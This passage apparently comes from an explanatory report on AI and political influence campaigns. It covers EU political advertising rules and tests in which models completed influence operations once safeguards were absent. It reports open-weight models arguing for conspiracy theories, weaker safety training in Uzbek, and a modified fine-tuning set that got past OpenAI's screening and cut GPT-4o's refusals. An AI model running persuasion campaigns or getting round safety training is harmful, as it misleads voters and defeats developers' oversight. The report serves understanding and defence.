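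Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. Safeguards are therefore the main barrier to the models doing much of this work.

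### European advertising rules

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 covers political advertisements whether people or AI systems write them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite it as part of a wider move toward compulsory disclosure. The regulation requires political ads to carry a label identifying the sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people have given explicit consent. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising there in the three months before an election.

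These rules would make the landlords' association put its name on its accusation, so readers could see who gains from it. But the regulation covers messages that serve a political actor or aim to influence voting or legislation, and the association could claim that its ad does neither. A song that spreads because people share it may never count as advertising. The rules also depend on sponsors telling the truth, and the buyers in the Qatar campaign concealed their client. Even an accurate label wouldn't show whether the accusation is fair.

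### Models outside the companies' control

Operators who want to avoid company rules can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off their access. In a student project, Begmuratov ran the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation on four open-weight models with 100 conspiracy theories, and the models argued for 85% to 100% of them. Safety training also worked less well in small models when they used Uzbek, a language with relatively little training data. Campaigns in such languages may therefore meet even fewer refusals.

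Open-weight models can be useful without being the best available. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small one as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, and the pro-Russian sites that Icard and colleagues studied may have used open-weight models.

Customers can sometimes remove the safeguards from a company's own model too. OpenAI lets customers train its models further on their own examples and screens those examples for harmful material. Kowal and colleagues got past the screening with a modified training set. GPT-4o had refused 9% to 39% of requests to argue for extreme acts, depending on the type of act, but after this training it refused at most 2%.

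A company can fix such a weakness in a model it still controls, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The main remaining defence against downloaded models is to remove messages from the platforms where people see them, but this did not end the Qatar campaign, which returned after Meta removed its first network.
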